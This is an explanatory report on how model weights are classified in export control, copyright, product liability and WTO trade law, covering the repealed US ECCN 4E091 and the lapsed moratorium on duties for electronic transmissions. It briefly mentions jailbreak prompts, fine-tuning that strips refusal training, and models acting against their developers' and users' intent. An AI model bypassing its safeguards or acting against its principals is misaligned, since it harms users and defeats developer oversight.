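# Are AI model weights goods, services or technology? How the law classifies them and who answers for the harm a model does

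## What model weights are and why their legal category matters

Model weights are the numbers that a trained AI model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer works through a very large body of examples and adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, which people can copy, sell, post online or steal. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can reproduce the model.

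Export officials, customs officers, copyright courts and judges in injury cases now have to deal with model weights using categories that legislators mostly wrote for machines, blueprints, books and, later, ordinary software. The choice of category can decide whether a developer needs a licence before sending a model abroad, and who pays when the model injures somebody.

### What is in the file

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the weights as a record of what a model has learned in training. A model also has an architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights. Someone who had the weights without a description of the architecture would have a long list of numbers and no obvious way to use it.

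Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes (16 bits). The size of the file is then the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, times two bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 gigabytes

Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same figure for a Meta model of that size, and 35 gigabytes for a version that uses half a byte per weight. Real files are close to the larger figure. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the user gagan001 added up the files of a 70-billion-parameter model and got about 138 gigabytes (*How come the total size of the model is 138GB ?*).

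Many laptops can hold that much. The largest published models are bigger but still easy to carry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported a release in October that would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on one external drive. Running a model of that size is much harder than storing it. Some published models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough for a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

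*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026), a paper on copyright, describes weights as static files that change only if someone retrains the model. Conversations with a chatbot therefore don't change its weights, and neither do filters that a company places between the model and its users. Anyone who obtains the weights gets them without the filters.

### How a model reaches someone

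A model can reach a person or a firm as a downloaded file, over an API, inside an application, or as a derivative of another model. Who holds the weights afterwards matters a great deal legally.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download as a file. NTIA points out that after release, the developer can neither withdraw the weights nor see what people do with them. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can still share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party could control it. Very large models are a little easier to control because they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent a legal demand to take them down.

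An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. With API access, the user sends an input over the network and receives an output, while the weights stay on the supplier's computers. The leading American laboratories have traditionally sold their models this way, according to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). A model whose developer keeps the weights is called a closed-weight model. Its supplier can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, or fix a fault for everyone at once. With open weights, a fix reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). People have still bypassed the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and sometimes by fine-tuning a model through the API.

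Many people meet a model only inside an application, such as a chatbot on a website or an advice app on a phone. The application's maker may keep a downloaded copy of the weights or send every question to another company's API, and the user may have no way to tell which. Recital 97 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as AI systems on their own (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The company that trained the model and the company that sells the system may have no contact with each other and may be in different countries.

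A derivative is a model made from another model. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Compression makes the file smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits or removing some weights. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers can also merge several models into one.

Compression and distillation both produce smaller models. Hugging Face's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* documents a copy of a Meta model that stores the same weights less precisely, using 8 bits each instead of 16, which cuts the file size by about half. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents a model with 30 billion parameters and new weights, which Meta distilled from its larger model Muse. Distillation can also work without the original file, because outputs from an API are enough to train on.

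Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can erode this training even without malicious intent. NTIA reports that some people remove the safeguards on purpose and distribute the modified models. Lawyers have little settled vocabulary for these changes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) observes that terms such as "modification" and "linking" are fairly well defined for software code, but models can have a much broader range of derivatives.

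A developer can distribute one model through several of these channels at once. Meta released its 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open in October through Hugging Face, cloud platforms and API providers, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* (2026). Under the AI Act, supplying a model through any of these channels can place it on the EU market. *EU AI Act unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists the European Commission's examples, including an API, a public repository, a physical copy and a mobile app. The supply must be in the course of a commercial activity, but it can be free.

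### The legal terms

*Goods* are things that people can own and deliver, and on which a customs officer can charge a duty at the border. Governments disagree about whether a digital file can be a good. Weights resemble goods in that a supplier can hand them over, but the supplier still has them afterward. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes weights as non-rival, because one person's use leaves just as much for others, and as non-excludable once they leak, because the owner can no longer keep anyone out.

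A *service* is something that one party does for another without handing over a thing. API access fits this description well, since the customer pays for answers and never holds the model. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares API access to renting and open weights to owning, and reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the API use of US enterprises. The division is less clear for an app that runs a downloaded model on the seller's own servers, because the seller has the file but the customer receives only a service.

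In export control, *technology* means only the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending it abroad can require a licence, even when nothing physical moves. A US export rule once put the weights of some advanced models in this category.

*Software* is a set of instructions for a computer, and programmers and lawyers have long argued over whether weights qualify. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because they instruct a machine rather than a human. *Back to basics* (jzb, 2025), by an editor at the Linux news site LWN, takes a similar view in a discussion of a proposal on AI models in the Debian operating system, reasoning that people use a model to get a task done, unlike an audio file or a PDF. But a weights file arguably contains no commands, only data that a separate and often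 short program reads. The label has consequences for companies, and Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's alert, warns them that open-weight models raise different legal questions from both hosted AI services and traditional open-source software.

In liability law, a *product* is an item whose maker can be liable for harm from its defects without proof of carelessness, a rule called strict liability. Under fault liability, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless or worse. If a car's brakes fail because of a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found, the manufacturer may still have to pay under strict liability, but probably not under fault liability. The difference is large for AI because evidence of carelessness would lie in training records that only the developer has. IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* explains that the EU's revised Product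 Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, and that the EU formally withdrew its proposal for common fault rules on AI in early 2025.

The cause of the harm matters as well as the legal category of the weights. *Misuse* is harm that a person uses the model to do, such as fraud or a cyberattack. *Misaligned behaviour* is harm from the model acting against what its developer and its user intended. A court can start with the wrongdoer in a misuse case, but misaligned behaviour may involve no such person, and the claim then falls on whoever made, changed or supplied the model. Ordinary bad advice does not fit either term neatly, because nobody intended it but it may come from a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a wrong aim learned in training.

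### No general law on weights

No general law defines model weights, and where a statute does, its definition applies only to that statute. California's SB 53, a safety law for large AI developers whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, introduces its terms with the words "For purposes of this chapter". It defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model, which means a model trained with a very large amount of computation, so the same kind of number in a small model is not a "model weight" under that law. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models apply "solely to the AI Act and not to other Union laws", according to its *General FAQ*.

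Courts may have to decide two separate copyright questions about model weights. The first is whether the weights contain a copy of someone else's work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US statute doesn't help answer this, because its definition of a copy contradicts itself when read literally. The second is whether the developer owns a copyright in the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* considers this unlikely, since copyright requires a human author, though no precedent has settled it. Weights could infringe someone else's copyright without being protected by copyright themselves.

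Lawyers have also tried to fit weights into other categories. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers the special EU right for databases, which covers collections of independent items that a user can access one by one. Weights fit this definition uneasily because a single weight means little by itself. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law, effective 1 January 2027, that treats weights as something that can be stolen and requires large developers to protect them against theft and tampering.

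These answers can differ without anyone having made a mistake. An export officer has to decide whether a transfer would give a foreign government a dangerous capability, so the officer looks at what the file enables and where it is going. A judge in an injury case has to decide who should bear a loss, so the judge looks at who made the file and who sold it. The officer can treat the file as technology while the judge treats it as a product, and neither has to follow the other. This causes problems for people who must comply with both sets of rules, and for people whose injuries neither set covers.

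### Lab L, firm F and the injured user

In a hypothetical case, Lab L in the United States trains a model, M, with 3×10^25 operations. (An operation is one step of arithmetic, and the total is the usual measure of the computation used in training.) L offers M over an API and publishes its weights on a hosting site. Firm F, in Singapore, downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model with 2×10^24 operations, one fifteenth of what L used, and sells an advice app in Germany. A user there follows the app's advice and suffers a physical injury.

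The user might try to hold L, F or the host of the file liable. L made the model and knows most about why it behaves as it does, but L has no contract with F, never saw the app and cannot recall the weights. F chose the model, altered it and took the user's money. But the flaw may have been in M from the start, in which case F could hardly have found it by reading billions of numbers. The host stored the file and had no part in the app. Had F used L's API instead, the weights would never have left L's computers, and L could have cut F off after the first complaint. But the weights have crossed one border and the app another, and nobody may be liable.

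## The US export class for model weights and the remote access rule that removed it

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration added a category specifically for model weights to US export regulations. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and a new rule deleted it on 19 November 2026. The officials who wrote the category had to decide what kind of thing a weights file is and when a modified copy counts as the same item. Their successors chose to control the chips that train and run models, and left weights off the control list.

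### ECCN 4E091

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern US exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, administers them and keeps a list of controlled items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Its first digit stands for a field, such as computers, and its letter for a kind of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. An exporter checks the entry against the destination and recipient to see whether the export needs a licence.

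The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 to the technology group for computers, with the heading "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" A technical note defined parameters, also called "model weights," as any values learned during training.

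The Bureau used computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities and accepted that better measures might appear. It set the line above most models of the day. Weights below 10^26 operations were already in storage around the world, and foreign suppliers offered similar models, so the Bureau thought that controls on them would be ineffective. (Some safety laws also use computation thresholds, for other purposes.)

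The technical notes explained how to count. In the simplest network, with N weights and D training examples, each example takes 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out the corrections, or 6ND in total. As a rough illustration, take a language model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

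This is about one sixteenth of the threshold. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

The Bureau anticipated that developers might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the source model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished outputs of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 to train. The total would be at least 2.4 × 10^26, and the small model would need a licence too.

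The licence requirement applied to every destination. The Bureau presumed approval for recipients headquartered in 19 listed places, including the United States, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and a licence exception could remove the need to apply if the weights were going to a secure storage site. The Bureau presumed denial for companies headquartered anywhere else, including Singapore, India and Switzerland.

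### Whether a parameter file is technology or software

Under the EAR, technology includes information needed to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item, such as drawings and manuals that an engineer reads and applies. The regulations define software as a collection of programs.

A weights file fits neither definition well. The best argument for calling it technology is that it is information nobody can operate the model without, but no engineer learns how to build or operate anything by reading billions of numbers. The software definition fits no better, because the instructions are in separate code. In some respects the weights are more like a part of the item than information about it, and the control list has no group for parts of a program that are not themselves programs.

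The Bureau described AI models as "software programs" and, in the same document, discussed the new entry under the heading "AI Model Weights Technology Controls". These descriptions are consistent if the model is the program and the weights are information needed to run it.

Whether weights were classed as technology or object code mattered inside US laboratories. Under the EAR, sending an item out of the United States is an export, but so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. This is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to that person's country. The rule does not cover object code. If weights were technology, a laboratory in California could therefore have needed a licence before a foreign engineer on its own staff could work with them. The Bureau removed most of this problem by exempting permanent regular employees of companies headquartered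 in the United States and the other listed countries.

### The exclusion for published weights

The EAR generally do not cover published technology and software. Material counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on a public website. A note to 4E091 confirmed that the entry did not cover published parameters, so a developer of an open-weight model needed no licence, whatever the model's size.

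Some developers require users to accept limits on use or redistribution before downloading open-weight models, and a strict reader could argue that these weights are then not available without restrictions. The Bureau does not seem to have intended that reading, since it contrasted "closed" weights with weights that developers make publicly available and said plainly that it was not controlling open-weight models.

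The Bureau's reasons were partly about the state of the field in early 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in publication, which could let small research groups study safety and small companies build specialised products, such as translation applications. It concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

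A second note excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable model with published weights. Nobody would have much reason to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. The threshold would therefore have risen with every strong open release, including one from a Chinese company. To find out whether the note excluded a model, exporters could rely on official guidance or ask the Bureau to classify it.

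Under this exclusion, a laboratory could have needed a licence to send unpublished model weights to one hospital in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights for everyone in the world. The guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced in the AGORA AI policy database as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), ended with an explicit exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Companies with valuable closed models had strong commercial reasons not to publish them.

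### Who had to do what

The first duty fell on the exporter, which could be the developer or a customer that had lawfully received the weights and wanted to pass them on. The exporter had to classify the model and either obtain a licence or qualify for the exception. An exporter using the exception also had to make sure that the recipient had the required security measures.

A cloud company may train a model for a customer and then hand over the weights. If the customer is the US subsidiary of a foreign firm, the handover can take place entirely within the United States, and the export happens later, when the subsidiary sends the weights to its parent. The Bureau added a warning to its compliance guidance, red flag 28, for training a 4E091 model for any entity headquartered outside the listed countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so,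 either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the warning could be aiding and abetting a violation.

Data centres that wanted approved status from the Bureau, which let them receive large numbers of advanced chips without separate licences, had to protect any controlled weights they stored. Under the guidelines in the AGORA copy, an operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, keep records of usage, vet staff and obtain an independent security certificate every year. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights. Where someone could extract the whole file in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-secured API. For a file of 2 terabytes, this works out as follows:

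2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds in half a year ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

An ordinary home internet connection is faster than that. Most useful connections to a large model would therefore have fallen under the stricter requirement.

API customers had no comparable duties. The same guidelines stated that providing API access to models, or computing power to run them, was "not prohibited", and that this would change only if the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States. The Bureau described the difference as deliberate, because controlling where weights were stored allowed it to leave people around the world free to use the most advanced models through applications and APIs.

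### Models trained abroad and modified versions

Developers could easily have avoided a control limited to weights made in the United States by training elsewhere. The Bureau therefore also applied 4E091 to some foreign models, using a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad with US technology. Earlier rules of this kind covered things like chips from foreign factories. In the version for weights, the "plant" was a computer cluster outside the United States containing chips subject to US controls, and the weights were its product. The rule thus treated weights as a kind of factory output when determining jurisdiction, although the control list classified them as technology.

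A French company that trained an unpublished model with 10^26 operations on such chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. The Bureau argued that the danger was the same wherever a model was trained. It also argued that training at this scale required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

A controlled foreign model stayed in the entry after it was modified. A note to the rule covered versions that someone had further trained or changed through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". A quantized file, which uses fewer bits per weight, is a different sequence of bytes but remained the same controlled item. This makes sense for export control, because the compressed copy keeps most of the abilities that made the original worth controlling.

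The rule treated derivatives more generously when the starting point was a published model. Further training left the derivative outside 4E091 unless it used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations (a quarter of 10^26) or 25 percent of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have risen to 10^26. The Bureau's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but a company close to the limit would have had to rely on the wording of the entry, since the introduction is only an explanation.

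Approved data centres had a separate 25 percent allowance. They generally could not train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one there if the extra training used no more than 25 percent of the original operations. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25. Unlike the allowance for published models, which determined whether a new file was controlled, this one determined what an operator could do with a file that already was.

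### The case for controlling weights, and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that weights were the part of a model that a hostile government or group would find hardest to replace. Developers often publish the architecture, and outsiders can reverse engineer much of the supporting code. Producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. A government that restricts those chips therefore has a reason to restrict the weights too, since anyone who obtains the weights no longer needs the chips to train the model.

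Second, the Bureau argued that someone who holds the weights can remove safeguards more easily. It also considered the damage from a single leak permanent, because a terrorist organisation that obtained a copy could keep using it indefinitely. It hoped that a slower, staged release would give developers time to understand each generation of models and prepare mitigations.

The ease of copying weights is an argument both for and against the control, because it makes a leak serious but also makes the control hard to enforce. A customs officer can open a crate and count chips, but a file that fits on one external drive can leave the country over an ordinary network connection. A licence requirement mostly restrains companies that intend to obey the law, since thieves are already breaking other laws. The security duties for storage sites partly solved this problem because they did not depend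 on anyone catching the file at the border. That probably made them the most useful part of the weights controls, though they applied only to sites that wanted approved status or used the licence exception.

A harder objection is that the control worked only while the best published models remained clearly behind the best closed ones, and the rule gave the Bureau no power to keep them behind. Even if a model's weights were never published, customers could use its API to train another model on its outputs. The rule for counting generated data would have covered some of these models, but officials could have enforced it only if they could find out how a foreign laboratory had trained them.

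The weights entry would not have affected most transactions at first. The Bureau expected about 800 additional submissions from the whole rule, most of which concerned chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from industry and US allies against the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole. The chip provisions limited how much computing power most countries could buy, which gave their governments more to object to than a control on a few closely held files.

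### From controlling weights to controlling remote access

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it left the text in the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, this created uncertainty about which parts still applied, since some had only repeated earlier guidance. The formal repeal came in the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed 4E091 and the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The Bureau kept some other parts, including the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips.

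The new rule mainly targets the sale of computing capacity over a network, which export law had long left alone. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that such a sale is not in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no equipment, software or technology. That view made sense when the concern was the hardware, but it also meant that a Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips could rent them in a data centre in another country. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with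 controls on physical shipment.

The new § 744.24 of the EAR does this by requiring a licence for the chips, without treating the rental itself as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country in the Bureau's group D:5. That group consists of countries subject to US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also covers customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is in one of these places. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

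"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that roughly multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 falls into the most tightly controlled class, and 2,500 such chips add up to the threshold. So do about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, which score roughly 16,000 each. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed many foreign customers to buy 26,900,000 units a year under a simplified exception, an amount that the Bureau then considered well below what training the most advanced models required. The new threshold can therefore catch customers who are renting far too little to train a leading model. The limit also applies to linked data centres that share their resources, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

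Operators may also need a licence because of later changes. Under the EAR, a change in the use or user of an item within one foreign country can count as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. If a data centre in Malaysia first serves local banks and later starts to sell large amounts of computing to a Chinese laboratory, the owner or operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

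The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security. It also added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

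Under the old rule, a cloud provider that trained a controlled model for a foreign customer had to consider where the finished file would go, whereas the new rule concerns whether the customer may use the chips. Once a customer has lawfully trained a model abroad, no entry specific to model weights on the US control list stops it from taking the file home.

### What still reaches weights

Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR if they are in the United States or of US origin, even without an entry on the control list. They would normally fall into EAR99, the residual class for items the list does not name. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence, but they need one for embargoed destinations, companies on the Entity List, and certain uses. Part 744 restricts exports when the exporter knows that an item is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.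 It also restricts exports to some military and intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. A laboratory could therefore need a licence to send weights to a weapons institute but not to send the same file to a supermarket chain in the same country.

These controls depend on what the exporter knows about the recipient, so they don't suit open weights, where the developer usually does not know who will download the file. Published weights are also outside the EAR. Some restrictions, however, apply to people instead of items. An American who knowingly helps a foreign weapons programme can need a licence for that help even if everything involved is public. An engineer could legally publish a model without a licence but break the law by fine-tuning it for a foreign missile project without one.

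### Europe and China

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, resembles the US system, partly because both draw on the same international lists. It defines software as a collection of programs and technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods. Exporting includes sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them electronically. A company that put an unpublished controlled file on a server for a customer in Singapore would therefore be exporting it. The EU's control list still had no equivalent of 4E091 after its 2025 update. Unlisted items can still require authorisation if they may be used for weapons of mass destruction or, in countries under an arms embargo, for military purposes.

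China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, and exporters need government approval to transfer anything restricted. In 2020 the government added several AI-related entries, including technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis. These entries describe what a technology does, whereas 4E091 depended on how much computation had gone into training. Chinese law also defines transfers broadly, to include those made through trade, investment or technical cooperation. A foreign company that buys a Chinese AI developer may therefore need approval for the technology that comes with it, even if nobody separately sends a weights file abroad.

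### Recipients and behaviour

Under all these systems, officials decide who may receive an item and for what purpose. 4E091 applied to a closed model because of the computation used to train it, regardless of whether the model refused dangerous requests. The security conditions protected the weights from theft, and approved data centres also had to keep controlled items away from certain military users and from uses such as unlawful surveillance. These rules addressed misuse by people, and the weights controls included no test or standard for misaligned behaviour. A developer with a valid licence could lawfully export a model that gave its users dangerous advice.

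Lab L's model M was outside 4E091 both because L had trained it with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and because L had published the weights. Firm F's fine-tuning used 8 percent of the 2.5 × 10^25 operations that the entry allowed for derivatives of published models. Under the November 2026 rule, F may need a licence to bring advanced chips into Singapore, but not to download M or to sell its app in Germany. Neither rule gives the injured user a claim against L or F.

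## The end of the WTO ban on digital customs duties: goods or services in trade law

Trade agreements govern what an importing country may do when an item arrives, such as charge a customs duty or require a safety test. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), who include most of the world's governments, promised not to charge duties on "electronic transmissions". That promise lapsed in March 2026, and the members had never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good or a service.

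### GATT and GATS

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Each WTO member lists the highest duty it may charge on each kind of product, and customs officers use an international numbering system, the Harmonized System, to find the line that applies. Once a foreign product is in the country, the government may not treat it worse than a similar domestic one. Another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), adds conditions for mandatory product rules, such as a limit on lead in toys.

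The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser. A few obligations apply to nearly all services, above all the obligation to treat suppliers from all member countries equally. But a government has to open its market to foreign suppliers and treat them as well as local ones only in the sectors on its list of commitments. GATS also separates four ways, or modes, of supplying a service: across a border, to a customer who travels abroad, through a local branch, or by sending staff. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* (2024) points out that AI could fall under several modes, and that a government's obligations may differ between them.

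Neither GATT nor GATS settles whether a downloaded file is a good or a service. GATT does not define goods. GATS defines services as "any service in any sector" except those that governments supply as part of their public functions, so the definition is circular. Goods do not have to be solid, since the Harmonized System has a heading for electricity. One government measure can also fall under both treaties. The WTO's Appellate Body (its appeal court) held this in a 1997 dispute over licences to import bananas, because the licences affected both the fruit and the companies that distributed it.

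### The moratorium of 1998

In May 1998 WTO ministers agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that this moratorium was a political promise outside the WTO's enforceable treaties, so no member could bring a case over a breach. It needed regular renewal, and it lapsed temporarily after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, when members disagreed over other subjects.

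The ministers did not define an electronic transmission. India, Indonesia and South Africa, among others, took the moratorium to cover only the signal that carries a file, not its content. Some trade scholars thought it also covered products that had once crossed borders in physical form, such as films and software. A group of richer and poorer members, including Japan, Canada and Costa Rica, argued that it covered the signal and everything sent over it, since a duty-free signal would mean little if governments could tax the content.

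Suppose a company pays $1 million for a copy of a closed model's weights, and the importing country has a 10 percent duty on software. If the moratorium covered only the carrier, the country could have charged about $100,000 while it was in force, because nearly all the value is in the content. Under the broad reading, which also covers the content, the duty was zero. The view based on formerly physical products is harder to apply because few people ever sold a trained model on a disk, but weights are similar enough to software that a government could have argued either way.

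In 2018 Indonesia created heading 99.01 in its national tariff for software and other digital goods sent electronically, with a duty of zero. It considered this consistent with the moratorium, which it read as allowing duties on content. According to Jose, no other WTO member is known to have done the same. Indonesia has since promised the United States that it will remove these tariff lines.

Several developing countries wanted to remain free to charge duties because trade was moving from physical products to downloads. They rely more on customs revenue than rich countries do, and some hoped that duties would protect young domestic technology firms. Supporters of the moratorium answered that the revenue would be small, that consumption taxes raise money more efficiently, and that duties would raise costs for every business using foreign software. The argument for consumption taxes is strong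 where a country has a working tax administration, but many of the countries that objected to the moratorium lack one.

### Yaoundé and after

Ministers had agreed in 2024 that the moratorium would end at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. At that conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted the customary two years. The ministers reached no decision, and the moratorium expired.

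Two smaller groups of members have since agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, including the content. On 28 March, 67 members announced that they would apply their Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which contains this ban, among themselves while they tried to bring it into the WTO's rulebook. The United States, which is not one of the 67, began a separate pact with 18 other members, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. By May that group had 23 members, who agreed not to charge one another duties from 8 May. Both groups have therefore adopted the broad reading of "electronic transmissions" as including content, which the full membership never accepted.

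WTO members disagree about the status of the larger group's agreement. In July, at the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences, India and Pakistan questioned how an agreement without the consent of all members could use the WTO's staff and Director-General. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States also denied that the deal was a WTO agreement. At the same meeting, the EU (2026) defended the interim arrangement but called restoring the moratorium for all members "the only viable long-term solution".

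WTO members do not look close to restoring the moratorium. In May, Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension, and Geneva Watch (2026), a newsletter on farm trade talks, reported that Brazil might reconsider if members committed to serious negotiations on agriculture. But the General Council made no decision on the moratorium at its meeting of 5–6 October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The Director-General said on 30 November that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive talks, and the next ministerial conference is due in 2028 (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)). The General Council could restore the moratorium before then, as it did in 2004.

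Jose does not expect governments to start charging duties soon, because they would first have to decide when a file is imported, where it comes from and what it is worth. Open weights are especially hard to value. If they are free to download, a duty set as a percentage of the price is zero. When there is no sale, WTO valuation rules require customs officers to use other methods, and the one based on production cost would mean dividing the cost of training a model among an unknown number of future downloads.

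### Disk, download and API

Weights on a disk are the easiest to classify, because the disk is a good. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), China argued that importing physical copies of films for cinemas was a matter of services, since the money came from showing them. The Appellate Body still applied China's commitments on trade in goods. By the same reasoning, a disk is still a good even if the model on it is worth more than the disk itself.

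When software is imported on a disk, a WTO decision on customs valuation dating from 1984 lets members charge duty on the value of the disk, not the software. The decision excludes storage media that contain integrated circuits, so it suits magnetic tape better than a modern solid-state drive.

The argument for calling a download a good is that the customer gets the same file as on the disk and can run it for years without the supplier, even if the supplier goes bankrupt. Also, if the classification depends on whether the file came by post or by cable, companies can choose their legal regime by choosing a delivery method.

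On the other side, GATT presupposes a customs border and a tariff heading, and a file sent without a physical carrier normally crosses no such border and has no such heading. Lawyers who favour classifying weights as services also cite another part of the *China – Publications* ruling. China had opened its market for "sound recording distribution services" and argued that this covered only physical recordings. The Appellate Body held that it also covered distributing music electronically. On this view, a website that supplies weights for download is providing a distribution service.

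But a shop that sells shoes also provides a distribution service, and the shoes are still goods. The Appellate Body had to interpret a commitment on services and did not have to decide whether a music file was a good or a service. The ruling therefore supports applying GATS to a hosting site more clearly than it supports calling the weights a service.

API access is the closest of the three to a pure service. In *US – Gambling* (2005), a case Antigua and Barbuda brought against American bans on online betting, the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that GATS applies to services delivered over the internet. Someone could still argue that the file a customer receives when paying for a generated film is a good. The argument is weak for made-to-order output, because the customer is paying for the work as well as the file, but WTO members have not ruled it out.

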